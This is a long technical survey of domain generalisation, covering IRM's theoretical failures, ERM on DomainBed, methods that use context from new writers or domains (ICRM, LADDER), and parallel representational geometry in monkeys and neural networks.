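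Several unstable features can add up to one that looks stable. Suppose digits have a colour and a frame, both measured on a numerical scale with the same amount of random variation. In the first environment, the label shifts colour by 3 units and the frame by 1. In the second, it shifts colour by 1 and the frame by 3. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum shifts by 4 in both environments. IRM would use this sum because it lowers the training error. If both links were reversed in a new environment, the sum would point to the wrong label. A third training environment with shifts of 2 and 1 would rule out the sum, which would shift by only 3 there. Each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and with enough equations, no such combination satisfies them all.

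This may explain why two environments were enough for Coloured MNIST, where colour is the only environmental feature. A photograph has many, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect realistic data to have far more environmental features than environments. They also prove that when $E \le d_e$, a rule based on environmental features alone can have a lower training error than the best invariant rule. Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a related guarantee for linear data that also requires more environments for larger representations. They called their result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

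Rosenfeld and colleagues show a further problem with non-linear encoders. A predictor can behave almost exactly like the best invariant rule on the training data, and come very close to the optimum of the penalised objective, yet give the same answers as ERM on nearly all inputs in environments sufficiently far from the training ones. If the environmental features are correlated with the label in the opposite direction there, its accuracy is close to zero. This is possible because the penalty only measures invariance on the training data, so an encoder can ignore colour for familiar inputs and use it for all others. IRM then works only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM would work about as well. However, the theorem doesn't show that training will find such a predictor.

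Kamath and colleagues also have a more encouraging result for families of environments in which every probability is an analytic function of some parameter, a strong form of smoothness. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, almost any two environments from the family are enough for the exact IRM condition to identify every rule that is invariant across the whole family. This is because an encoder can merge the inputs in only finitely many ways, and each is unlikely to look stable in two environments by chance. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, features vary continuously, so the learner can search through infinitely many mixtures for one that fits.

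### Errors that cancel in the penalty

Even when two environments suffice for exact IRM, the practical penalty can still select the wrong rule. Kamath and colleagues reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and changed the percentages. Shape was now right 90 per cent of the time everywhere. Colour was right 80 and 75 per cent of the time in the two training environments, and 10 per cent in the test. They compared exact IRM with the version that the penalty approaches as $\lambda$ grows, using squared error:

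| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version depended on colour even more than ERM did, although shape was now the better clue. For any digit, all three rules give outputs with the same sign, so they are equally accurate. They differ in how much their confidence drops when colour contradicts shape, and the loss measures this drop.

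This happens because the penalty checks only the overall scale of the outputs. When shape and colour both point to +1, the practical version outputs 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, it outputs 0.294, but the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. The first output is too high and the second too low, so scaling all outputs up would reduce the second error but increase the first. These effects cancel exactly in both environments, so the gradient is zero. An output of 0.294 still corresponds to different average labels in the two environments, which IRM was supposed to prevent.

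Adding any number of environments does not help if colour is right more than 72 per cent of the time in each of them, because the same rule still scores best. The failure was milder when real networks were trained on coloured digits with these percentages, where IRM and ERM had about the same test loss.

Limited data is also a problem, because chance differences between samples mean that an invariant rule will rarely look exactly invariant. In one example, Kamath and colleagues changed the percentages of three environments by at most half a point, and the strict version of the practical method switched from a useful rule to one that always outputs zero. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such noise, but there is no known principled way to choose it.

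### ERM on DomainBed

The choice of settings also matters in larger comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that published results were hard to compare because researchers had tested their methods with different data, networks and ways of choosing settings. The paper introduced DomainBed to test methods under the same conditions. Its first version contained seven datasets, nine algorithms and three criteria for model selection, the choice of one trained network among many with different settings. The paper also argues that a method for unseen domains is incomplete unless it specifies how to make this choice.

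In Coloured MNIST, the choice of validation data can determine which network is selected. If researchers choose the network with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training environments, they will prefer one that relies on colour, which scores 85 per cent, to one that relies on shape, which scores 75. Training on the first environment and choosing by accuracy on the second gives the same outcome, since colour scores 80 per cent there and shape 75. Only data in which the link with colour is much weaker or reversed would favour shape, and using the test environment for this reveals what the method was supposed to learn without it. So even if IRM produces a good network, ordinary validation may discard it.

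Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best methods across all the datasets. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the later published version of the study as finding that no algorithm in DomainBed beat ERM by more than 1 per cent. It also cites a 2025 study by Teterwak and colleagues in which ERM++, a version of ERM with additional tuning, outperformed earlier ERM baselines and all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. Some of the gains credited to invariance may therefore have come from better tuning. But these results are averages over particular datasets and do not show that ERM can handle a reversed correlation.

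### How many domains are enough?

If ERM is hard to beat, the number and variety of the training domains may matter more than the method. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) trained the same pretrained network on one, two, three or six domains from three image collections. Training on more domains generally reduced the gap between the error in the new domain and the average training error. The results fluctuated in one collection when photographs were the new domain, and the number of domains made less difference in another when clip art was the new domain. The researchers created the six domains by mixing the statistics of pairs of existing domains, so they added less variety than six separate sources would. A smaller gap can also come from a higher training error, so it doesn't always mean better performance in the new domain.

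Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat domains much as ordinary learning theory treats examples. They assume that the training domains and the new domain $D$ are random draws from the same population of domains, and that some rule in the learner's repertoire does reasonably well on all of them. The learner should find a rule $h$ for which

$$P_D\big[\text{err}_D(h) \le \tau\big] \ge 1 - \gamma$$

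so that its error exceeds the threshold $\tau$ in at most a small fraction $\gamma$ of domains.

The number of domains this requires depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, the learner has a rule that does clearly better than $\tau$ on the first group and worse than $\tau$ on the second. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. The upper and lower bounds that Dwork and colleagues prove on the required number of domains agree up to logarithmic factors. The dimension is at most about $d \log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is a standard measure of how rich the set of rules is and $\alpha$ is the margin by which the best rule stays below $\tau$. If all domains are similar in the relevant sense, the dimension is 1, even when the set of rules is very rich.

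To apply this result to coloured digits, suppose the learner can choose only between colour and shape, and $\tau$ is 30 per cent. Colour is right 85 per cent of the time in 19 of every 20 domains, and 10 per cent of the time in the other, reversed domain. The learner can reject colour only if its training data include a reversed domain, and it needs 59 random domains for a 95 per cent chance of that. Even then, ERM would choose colour, which is right about 81 per cent of the time on average, against 75 for shape. The method that Dwork and colleagues analyse instead minimises the error in the worst training domain, much as group DRO did for the birds, so it would switch to shape once the training data included a reversed domain.

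These guarantees assume plenty of data from each domain. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement of the form

$$N \ge \frac{a}{E} + b$$

where $N$ is the number of examples per domain, $E$ the number of domains, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the desired accuracy and the set of rules. More domains reduce the number of examples needed from each, but never below $b$. The derivation drops a positive term on the way, so the formula gives a minimum and not a number that is sure to suffice, and Zheng reports no experiments. The bound on the error in new domains also contains the distance between the training and test distributions, which no amount of training data from the old domains removes.

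The theory thus works well when new domains resemble a random sample of the old ones. Coloured MNIST is harder because nothing in its training environments suggests that the link with colour could reverse. IRM was designed to handle this case by extrapolating from the difference between 90 and 80 per cent, but the guarantees that this works still cover only special kinds of data.

### Do the benchmarks test the right shift?

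Supporters of IRM can reply that success on DomainBed is weak evidence of how well a method handles the problem IRM was built for. Zhu and colleagues argue that in the standard image benchmarks, a single classifier can do well in every domain. A picture of a dog has the same correct label whether it is a photograph, a painting or a sketch. If pooled training finds that classifier, there is nothing for an invariance penalty to correct. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, the best answer for a green digit that looks high differs between the training and test environments. Zhu and colleagues call such a change posterior drift, and find it in language tasks where annotators disagree about, for instance, whether a sentence is offensive.

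Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated part of this reply in 2019. Their paper ends with a dialogue between two students, who note that the relation between picture and label is often stable when people label pictures by looking at them, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding. If some rule is right in every environment, it is sensible to aim for zero training error, although finding the rule may take data from many environments. They expect invariance to help more when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a network must predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

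The reply explains why ERM does well on many benchmarks, but ERM can still fail when the relation between picture and label is stable. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label whatever the background, yet ERM did badly on waterbirds shown on land. The students in the dialogue suggest that this may happen because large networks trained on limited data tend to rely on simple features, and a background is often simpler than an animal.

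Posterior drift also raises a difficulty for IRM. In the test environment of Coloured MNIST, the best rule that ignores colour is right 75 per cent of the time. A network given the information that the link between colour and label is reversed could answer "low" for red and "high" for green and be right 90 per cent of the time. If shape keeps its relation to the label, unlabelled test digits would be enough to detect the reversal, because colour and shape point to the same answer for 65 to 70 per cent of the training digits but only 30 per cent of the test digits. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under posterior drift, methods that ignore the domain do worse than the best method that uses information about it.

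## Handwriting from new writers: using context instead of discarding it

Unlabelled examples from a new context can also settle what an ambiguous input means. Suppose Anna and Ben write only the digits 1 and 7, equally often. Anna draws a 1 as a stroke with a small flag at the top, and puts a bar through her 7s. Ben draws a 1 as a plain vertical line, and his 7 looks exactly like Anna's 1. If the two writers are equally common, a flagged stroke is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, so a predictor that ignores the writer can be right about it at most half the time.

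A predictor that first sees other digits by the same writer can do better, even if those digits are unlabelled. A barred 7 shows that the writer is Anna, and a plain line shows that it is Ben. Each digit has an even chance of being one of these shapes, so after $n$ digits the writer is still unknown with probability $2^{-n}$. Accuracy on the flagged stroke is therefore $1 - 2^{-(n+1)}$, which is 75 per cent after one digit and about 98 per cent after five.

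The stability condition fails here. The encoder recovers the stroke, and the readout was trained on many examples of it, but what the stroke means depends on who drew it. Adding the writer to the input makes the relation between input and label stable again, because a flagged stroke by Anna is always a 1.

### Summarising a context

According to Zhu and colleagues, Gilles Blanchard and colleagues introduced the problem of generalising to unseen domains in 2011, for the medical task of automatically sorting cell measurements. Their predictor already used context in this way, taking each input together with the distribution of unlabelled inputs from the same domain. This approach is called marginal transfer learning, after the statistical term for the distribution of inputs without their labels. Most later work looked instead for a predictor that needs only the input.

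Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, describe marginal transfer methods with a single formula. Alongside the new input $x_i$, the predictor receives an average over the earlier ones:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \phi(x_j)$$

The methods differ in the function $\phi$. Blanchard and colleagues used kernel functions, a classical way of comparing data points. Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), which Marvin Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a convolutional network to compute the summary.

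For Anna and Ben, an average that records the share of plain lines would be enough. But averaging can lose details of individual examples. Suppose the task is to count the earlier values that exceed the new one. The contexts 1, 5 and 2, 4 have the same mean, but for a new value of 1.5 the count is 1 in the first context and 2 in the second. A longer summary could separate them, but Gupta and colleagues argue that for this task its length would have to grow with the number of examples.

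### In-context risk minimisation

Their own method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), keeps all the earlier examples. Its name refers to in-context learning, the ability of language models to adapt to a task from the text of a prompt. In each training step, the method picks one environment at random, such as one writer, and draws a sequence of $t$ labelled images from it. The network predicts the label of each image from that image and the ones before it, but it does not see the earlier labels. Training minimises the total loss over the sequence:

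$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} \ell\big(h(x_j;\, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}),\, y_j\big)$$

The first image has no context, so the network is also trained to predict without any. In the test, the network receives unlabelled images from one new writer, one at a time. Its weights stay fixed, and only the list of earlier images grows. The network is an image encoder followed by a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer can weight the earlier images differently for each new one.

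Gupta and colleagues prove that, without context, an ideal version of ICRM gives the same answers as ordinary training (ERM). As the context $C_t$ from a training environment grows, it approaches the best predictor for that environment:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} H(Y \mid X, C_t) = H(Y \mid X, E)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. For the flagged stroke, it is 1 bit without context, ½ bit after one digit and ¼ bit after two. As more digits are added, it approaches zero, the value for a known writer. The theorem assumes that some function of the input and its context converges to whatever matters about the environment. It does not show that training will find such a function.

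New environments need a separate theorem with stronger assumptions. Suppose the letters e and l differ only in height, averaging 2 and 6 millimetres in training, and that a new writer's letters form two equally common clusters around 5 and 12 millimetres with the same spread. An algorithm can find these clusters without labels, then choose the naming that best matches the training data. It correctly names the shorter letters "e", even though the new writer's letters are much larger. But if this writer makes an e taller than an l, the algorithm swaps the two names and gets nearly every letter wrong. Gupta and colleagues prove that such an algorithm classifies letters optimally as long as the correct naming is the closer match. They do not prove that a network trained with ICRM behaves like it.

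### Results with new writers, hospitals and distortions

The handwriting test uses FEMNIST, a collection of digits and upper- and lower-case letters in 62 classes, sorted by writer. Gupta and colleagues trained on 262 writers, used 50 more to choose settings, and tested on another 35. They also tested rotated MNIST digits, the tissue images of Camelyon17 with a new hospital, and Tiny ImageNet-C, a set of small photographs with artificial distortions that mostly differed in kind from those in training. These are the average accuracies, by the number of unlabelled context images:

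| Dataset | ERM | ICRM, 0 images | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

On FEMNIST, 25 images by the same writer raised ICRM's accuracy by 8.5 points, and the next 75 added little. For the writer with the lowest accuracy, ICRM reached 70.6 per cent with 100 images, compared with 59.0 for ERM. ARM's average accuracy was fairly close to ICRM's, at 84.6 per cent, but it dropped to 49.5 without context.

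A control experiment shows that the grouping by writer matters. When the training sequences mixed images from all the writers, accuracy with 100 context images was only 80.9 per cent. Context also helped with the rotated digits, though less. They are an easier test because every test rotation also occurs in training, although the steepest ones are rare.

The other two datasets provide much weaker evidence for using context. Almost all of the advantage over ERM was present before the network was given any context images, and mixing the environments in training made hardly any difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on sequences produces a better encoder. The transformer alone does not explain the gain, since the same architecture trained without context scored only 50.1 per cent on the tissue images. But the frozen, pretrained encoder that Galstyan and colleagues used did about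 as well on their test hospital without any context, so other methods can produce a good encoder too.

### When context can help

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, work out when a set $S$ of unlabelled inputs from the same environment $E$ can improve a prediction. The set must add information about the answer that the input lacks, or $I(S; Y \mid X) > 0$. They prove that this requires two things:

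$$I(E; S \mid X) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(Y; E \mid X) > 0$$

The first condition is that a single input must not already reveal the environment. If Anna always wrote in blue ink and Ben in black, the ink would identify the writer, and further samples would add nothing. A network trained to ignore colour would lose this clue and need the samples again. The second condition is that the environment must carry information about the answer. If Anna and Ben formed their digits identically but used different paper, knowing the writer would not help. Together, the conditions are sufficient if the set identifies the environment exactly, but not in general.

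Researchers can check both conditions by training networks with and without the extra information. Müller and colleagues did this for PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and found that one picture was enough to identify the style almost perfectly. On Office-Home, additional pictures helped to identify the style, but even the correct style label did not improve object recognition. Context brought no benefit on either dataset, so a method that uses it is unlikely to show an advantage on these two standard benchmarks for unseen domains.

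The new environment must also resemble those in training. Müller and colleagues trained networks to predict bicycle rentals from the weather in spring, summer and autumn, then tested them on winter. With context, the squared error rose from 2.09 in the familiar seasons to 5.7 in winter, and without context from 2.21 to 6.08. Context could identify the season as unusual, but it did not enable the network to predict how people would behave in it.

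### Annotators and reviewers

The environment carries information about the answer in the case of posterior drift, where the best answer to the same input changes between domains. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much domain information can reduce a predictor's error in this case. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest margin by which the best answer is more probable than the runner-up once the domain information is known. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that two random pieces of domain information for the same input call for different answers. The best predictor with domain information then has an error rate at least $\gamma\varepsilon/2$ lower than the best predictor without it. For the flagged stroke with a known writer, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is ½, so the guaranteed gain is 25 percentage points, while the actual gain is 50.

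The gains in their experiments vary widely. In one, a language model predicted how individual annotators had rated the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. Annotators often disagreed, and ordinary training reached only 49.1 per cent accuracy. Adding each annotator's demographic profile, such as age and the region where they grew up, raised this to 90.5 per cent. These profiles are a different kind of context from unlabelled samples. If the test annotators had also labelled training sentences, the model could have used detailed profiles to recognise them, so the result may not extend to new annotators.

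A test with product reviews is closer to the handwriting task. The model predicted the star ratings of reviews by 1,334 people who did not appear in training. For each prediction, it also received 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. With these extra reviews, average accuracy rose only from 72.2 to 73.4 per cent, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile rose from 55.1 to 56.4 per cent. So a reviewer's writing style seems to reveal little about how generously that person awards stars.

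Domain information can occasionally help even when one rule is right in every domain, because a limited network may not be able to represent that rule. On PACS, adding a short description of the style raised the accuracy of a readout on a small image encoder from 91.7 to 93.3 per cent. With a large encoder trained on pictures and captions, accuracy was 98.6 per cent with or without the description.

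### Using style to choose a classifier

A network that receives context as an input may also learn spurious correlations from it. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore keep style out of the classifiers and use it only to choose between them. LADDER trains one encoder for an image's content and another for its style, and discourages the content encoder from keeping information about the domain. It then freezes both encoders and trains a separate classifier for each training domain on the content encoder's output.

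When unlabelled images from a new domain arrive, LADDER measures the distance $d_e$ between their distribution of styles and that of each training domain $e$. It keeps the nearest domains and averages the scores of their classifiers with the weights

$$w_e = \frac{e^{-d_e/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest domain. If a new writer's style is at distance 1 from Anna's and 3 from Ben's, and $\tau$ is 1, Anna's classifier gets a weight of 0.88 and Ben's 0.12. The approach therefore combines discarding with using context, since each classifier works on content alone while the style of the whole domain determines which classifiers count.

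Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on satellite images from new years and on camera-trap pictures from new locations:

| Method | Satellite images, accuracy | Camera traps, accuracy | Camera traps, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| ARM | 47.9 | 54.1 | 14.7 |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7 | 44.4 | 4.5 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 61.7 | 11.6 |

On the satellite images, equal weights did almost as well as weights based on matching styles, so the gain came mainly from the encoders and separate classifiers, not from matching styles. On the camera-trap pictures, matching styles raised accuracy by 17 points. But LADDER's macro F1, which counts every class equally, was lower than ARM's. This suggests that LADDER did well mainly on common classes. Places that look alike may also have similar animals, so part of its advantage could come from better guesses about which species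 to expect.

LADDER also required knowing which test pictures came from the same camera. Similarly, ICRM's context images are supposed to share an environment. This requirement is easy to meet for a camera or a notebook, but harder for a pile of unsorted letters.

### When the context misleads

The main argument for discarding context is that a context unlike any in training can mislead a predictor that uses it. Suppose a third writer, Clara, draws her 1 with a flag, as Anna does, but also writes the letter l as a plain vertical line. A predictor trained on Anna and Ben associates the plain lines with Ben, so it confidently classifies every flagged stroke as a 7. It is wrong every time, while a predictor that ignored the writer and guessed would be right half the time. Gupta and colleagues themselves warn that a network may learn harmful spurious correlations from context.

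Correcting for context also requires knowing which context is relevant. In *Context is All You Need*, Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026) adjust a network's representation of an image by moving it towards the average representation of a training context and away from that of the test context. In their example, a network mistakes a cow on a beach for a French bulldog. Moving the representation towards farm scenes produces the correct label within a narrow range of strengths, but moving it too far produces "barn". Also moving it away from beach scenes widens that range. Moving it towards city scenes never produces the correct label. This example is a single picture, and the method assumes that both contexts are already known.

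One safeguard is to use the context to decide when to ignore it. Müller and colleagues tried this on Coloured MNIST, where the link between colour and label is reversed in the test environment. They compared the summary of a set of unlabelled digits with the nearest summaries from training. If the distance was small, they used an ordinary network that relied on colour, and if it was large, they switched to a network that ignored colour:

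| Method | Training environments | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.6 | 10.2 |
| Network that ignores colour | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Switching, based on a set of digits | 84.1 | 73.1 |
| Switching, based on single digits | 84.0 | 14.0 |

Single digits were not enough to detect the change, because every combination of shape and colour also occurs in training, but it could be detected reliably from the set. Switching is still less accurate than a network that knows the colours have reversed, which can reach 90 per cent. It also needs a sound rule to fall back on, such as shape in this task. Clara's flagged stroke has no such rule, because a predictor that ignores the writer can only guess.

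## Monkeys and networks: a readout trained in one context and tested in another

If a learner's representation stores the context along a separate direction, the learner can also keep the context and still answer as if it had discarded it. In the opening example, shape was one coordinate and colour the other. Neuroscientists have looked for this arrangement in monkeys and people by fitting a readout to neural activity in one context and testing it in another.

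Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2019) note in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre-frontal cortex* that neurons could represent an abstract variable by discarding all other information about the examples, but they could then represent only that variable. For example, a learner that has deleted colour can generalise about shape but not about colour. Bernardi and colleagues showed how a representation can hold several abstract variables at once, and found such representations in the monkey hippocampus, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and anterior cingulate cortex. A simulated multilayer network developed similar representations during ordinary training.

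The monkeys performed a serial reversal-learning task, in which the rule for earning a reward repeatedly changes to its opposite. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes a text version of a reversal task for people and language models. On each trial, the participant reads one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", answers "left" or "right", and learns how much money the answer earned. A hidden rule determines the correct answer for each word, and from time to time it switches without warning, which reverses all four answers. A learner that stores each word separately has to relearn four answers after a switch, but one that represents the rule as a variable can infer from a single error that the other three answers have reversed too. It still needs to know which word it is reading, so it has to represent both the word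 and the rule.

### Two measures of transfer

The most direct test is cross-condition generalisation performance, the accuracy of a readout in a condition left out of its training. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) explain it with coloured shapes in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*. Researchers train a linear readout to tell the red shapes apart, then test it on the blue ones.

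In the opening section's example, shape and colour are each coded as +1 or −1. The step from circle to square is (2, 0) for both red and blue items, so a shape readout fitted on red items also works on blue ones. The step from blue to red is (0, 2) for both squares and circles, so a colour readout fitted on squares also works on circles. Both readouts generalise, and the representation keeps both variables.

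The parallelism score measures this geometry without fitting a readout. It is the cosine of the angle between the two steps, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The 2022 paper *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* describes it as a way to identify a coding axis that several contexts share.

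A representation can contain shape without encoding it along parallel directions for different colours. Suppose each of four neurons responds to only one combination of colour and shape, so that a red square is (1, 0, 0, 0), a red circle (0, 1, 0, 0), a blue square (0, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle (0, 0, 0, 1). A readout fitted on all four items can separate squares from circles perfectly. But the step from circle to square is (1, −1, 0, 0) among red items and (0, 0, 1, −1) among blue ones, and these two directions are at right angles. A readout that uses the red step therefore gives both blue items the same score and cannot separate them.

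Fascianelli and colleagues studied two monkeys that did a task equally well, and found this difference between containing a variable and generalising it. Each picture told the monkey either to look at the same target as before or to switch to the other one. While the picture was visible, a readout from the first monkey's prefrontal cortex could recover both the picture's shape and the rule, but only the readout for shape transferred across conditions. In the second monkey, only the readout for the rule transferred. The monkeys' reaction times differed in a way consistent with these patterns. Equal accuracy therefore does not show that two learners have formed the same abstract variables.

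In these tests, the researchers left one condition out when training the readout, but the monkeys had already practised with all the pictures. Good transfer therefore shows that another part of the brain could learn something in one condition and apply it in another, but not that the monkey's own encoder would generalise to a context the monkey had never experienced.

### Why an exclusive-or breaks the scheme

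Some questions depend on shape and colour together. An exclusive-or (XOR) task might require "yes" for red squares and blue circles, and "no" for blue squares and red circles. Neither feature alone gives any information about the answer.

A linear readout cannot solve this task from the two coordinates. Let $s$ be the shape coordinate and $k$ the colour coordinate, and let the readout answer "yes" when the score $a + bs + ck$ is positive. The scores of a red square and a blue circle add up to $2a$ because their coordinates cancel, and so do the scores of a blue square and a red circle. The task requires the first sum to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible.

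The representation can solve the problem with a third coordinate, $\varepsilon sk$, which is positive for "yes" items and negative for "no" items. However, the step from circle to square is then $(2, 0, 2\varepsilon)$ among red items and $(2, 0, -2\varepsilon)$ among blue ones, and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{1 - \varepsilon^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the cosine is 0.6. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, the cosine is 0 and all four items are equally far apart. A readout can then learn any division of the items into two pairs, but what it learns about shape in one colour no longer transfers to the other. When $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, the cosine is negative, and a shape readout fitted on red items tends to misclassify blue ones.

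If a representation has a small third coordinate, a readout can learn the XOR, and shape and colour still transfer fairly well. The coordinate must be large enough to detect above the neural noise.

### Learning several tasks at once

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied what causes parallel directions to form. They described each stimulus by five continuous variables. One network scrambled these variables into a high-dimensional code in which each stimulus activated only about 4 per cent of the units. Readouts fitted to half of the stimuli generalised much worse to the other half when they used this code than when they used the original variables. A second network received the scrambled code and learned several yes-or-no tasks, each of which divided the five-dimensional space with a randomly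 placed flat boundary.

After the network had trained on a single task, its representation had collapsed onto one dimension, which distinguished "yes" from "no" and little else. With more tasks, the original variables reappeared in the representation. Johnston and Fusi then fitted a readout for a new task on half of the space and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy exceeded 90 per cent once the network had trained on eight tasks. When each task applied only to part of the space, 14 tasks were enough to exceed 90 per cent.

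The reason is that the tasks overlap. For a simplified network, the training loss for a stimulus $x$ is

$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \big[\operatorname{sign}(Ax) - W r(x)\big]_i^2$$

where $P$ is the number of tasks, each row of $A$ defines the boundary of one task, $r(x)$ is the representation and $W$ the readout. To reduce this loss, training strengthens the part of $r(x)$ that carries the correct answers. With $D$ underlying variables, this part has only about $\min(P, D)$ dimensions. Fifteen tasks on five variables therefore still call for about five dimensions, and a representation built from them serves all the tasks at once.

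This explanation also implies that training on many tasks should fail when the tasks have little in common. Johnston and Fusi made such tasks, which are similar to an XOR, by dividing the space into a grid and assigning each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. Each task then needs its own dimension, and a network trained only on these tasks did not recover the five variables. But a network that learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries kept strongly abstract representations even when it also had to learn more than 45 grid tasks. It added a small non-linear component for the grid tasks, much like the third coordinate above.

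The result supports training on varied tasks, as opposed to varied examples. But the second network had trained on stimuli from the whole space, so the half used for testing was new only to the readout.

### How parallel the directions become

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out how parallelism develops during training. For a network that represents squares and circles in red and blue, their abstraction score for shape is

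$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}} \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert}$$

where $u_{\text{red}}$ is the step from the average red circle to the average red square, and $u_{\text{blue}}$ is the same step among blue items. This is the parallelism score again. If a readout uses the direction $u_{\text{red}}$ and the scores of the blue items follow a bell curve, its error on the blue items is approximately

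$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\alpha\,\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue items along the readout's direction. If the blue squares and circles are far enough apart that $\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert / 2\sigma$ is 2, the error is about 2 per cent at $\alpha = 1$, 12 per cent at 0.6, 50 per cent at 0 and 88 per cent at −0.6.

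The formula assumes that the boundary between the answers lies midway between the blue squares and the blue circles. A readout that keeps its old boundary can fail even when $\alpha$ is 1 and the directions are parallel. For example, if red circles and squares lie at −1 and 1 on the shape axis, but blue ones lie at 2 and 4, a boundary at 0 classifies every blue item as a square. Moving the boundary to the average of some unlabelled blue items would correct this if both shapes were equally common.

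The theory traces $\alpha$ to the inputs and the training targets. Let $\nu$ be the strength of the XOR component divided by the strength of the shape component, so that $\alpha = (1 - \nu)/(1 + \nu)$. In the example with a third coordinate, $\nu$ is $\varepsilon^2$. Yang, Saxe and Latham call $\nu$ an inverse signal-to-noise ratio because the XOR component can only lower $\alpha$ for shape, although another task might need it. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the score at the end of training is

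$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

where $\nu_x$ belongs to the inputs and $\nu_y$ to the targets. If both are 0.25, $\alpha_\infty$ is 0.6. If either is zero, the directions become perfectly parallel, whatever the other is.

The choice of labels can therefore decide whether a readout will transfer. If the network must report shape and colour separately, $\nu_y$ is 0 and $\alpha_\infty$ is 1. If it must treat the four combinations as unrelated classes, $\nu_y$ is 1 and, with $\nu_x$ still at 0.25, $\alpha_\infty$ is 0.33. The network can learn to identify every item in both cases.

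Depth increases the influence of the targets. With $L$ hidden layers, the final layer ends with

$$\nu_\infty = \nu_x^{1/(L+1)} \, \nu_y^{L/(L+1)}$$

When $\nu_x$ is 1 and $\nu_y$ is 1/16, $\alpha_\infty$ is 0.60 with one hidden layer and 0.78 with three, and it approaches 0.88 as the number of layers grows. Depth improves the final score here because the directions are more parallel in the targets than in the inputs. If they were more parallel in the inputs, depth would make the score worse.

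More training doesn't always help either. If $\nu_x \nu_y$ is below 1 and the network starts with a low $\alpha$, the score rises above its final value before falling back. With smaller initial weights, the score gets closer to 1 and stays there longer. These results assume two binary concepts, highly symmetric data and a readout that is always optimal for the current representation. In experiments with small convolutional networks, which depart from these assumptions in major ways, greater depth and smaller initial weights still had the predicted effects.

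### The effect of non-linear units

Most networks apply a non-linear function, such as ReLU, to the output of each unit. Yang, Saxe and Latham prove that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, two common families of these functions multiply $\alpha$ by a factor between 0 and 1. Directions that are partly parallel before the function are therefore at most equally parallel after it.

ReLU also makes the result of training depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. In a linear network, targets with $\nu_y = 0$ guarantee parallel directions. With ReLU, and under some further symmetry assumptions, they guarantee this only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1. When the XOR component completely dominates the inputs, $\alpha$ approaches −1 even with $\nu_y = 0$.

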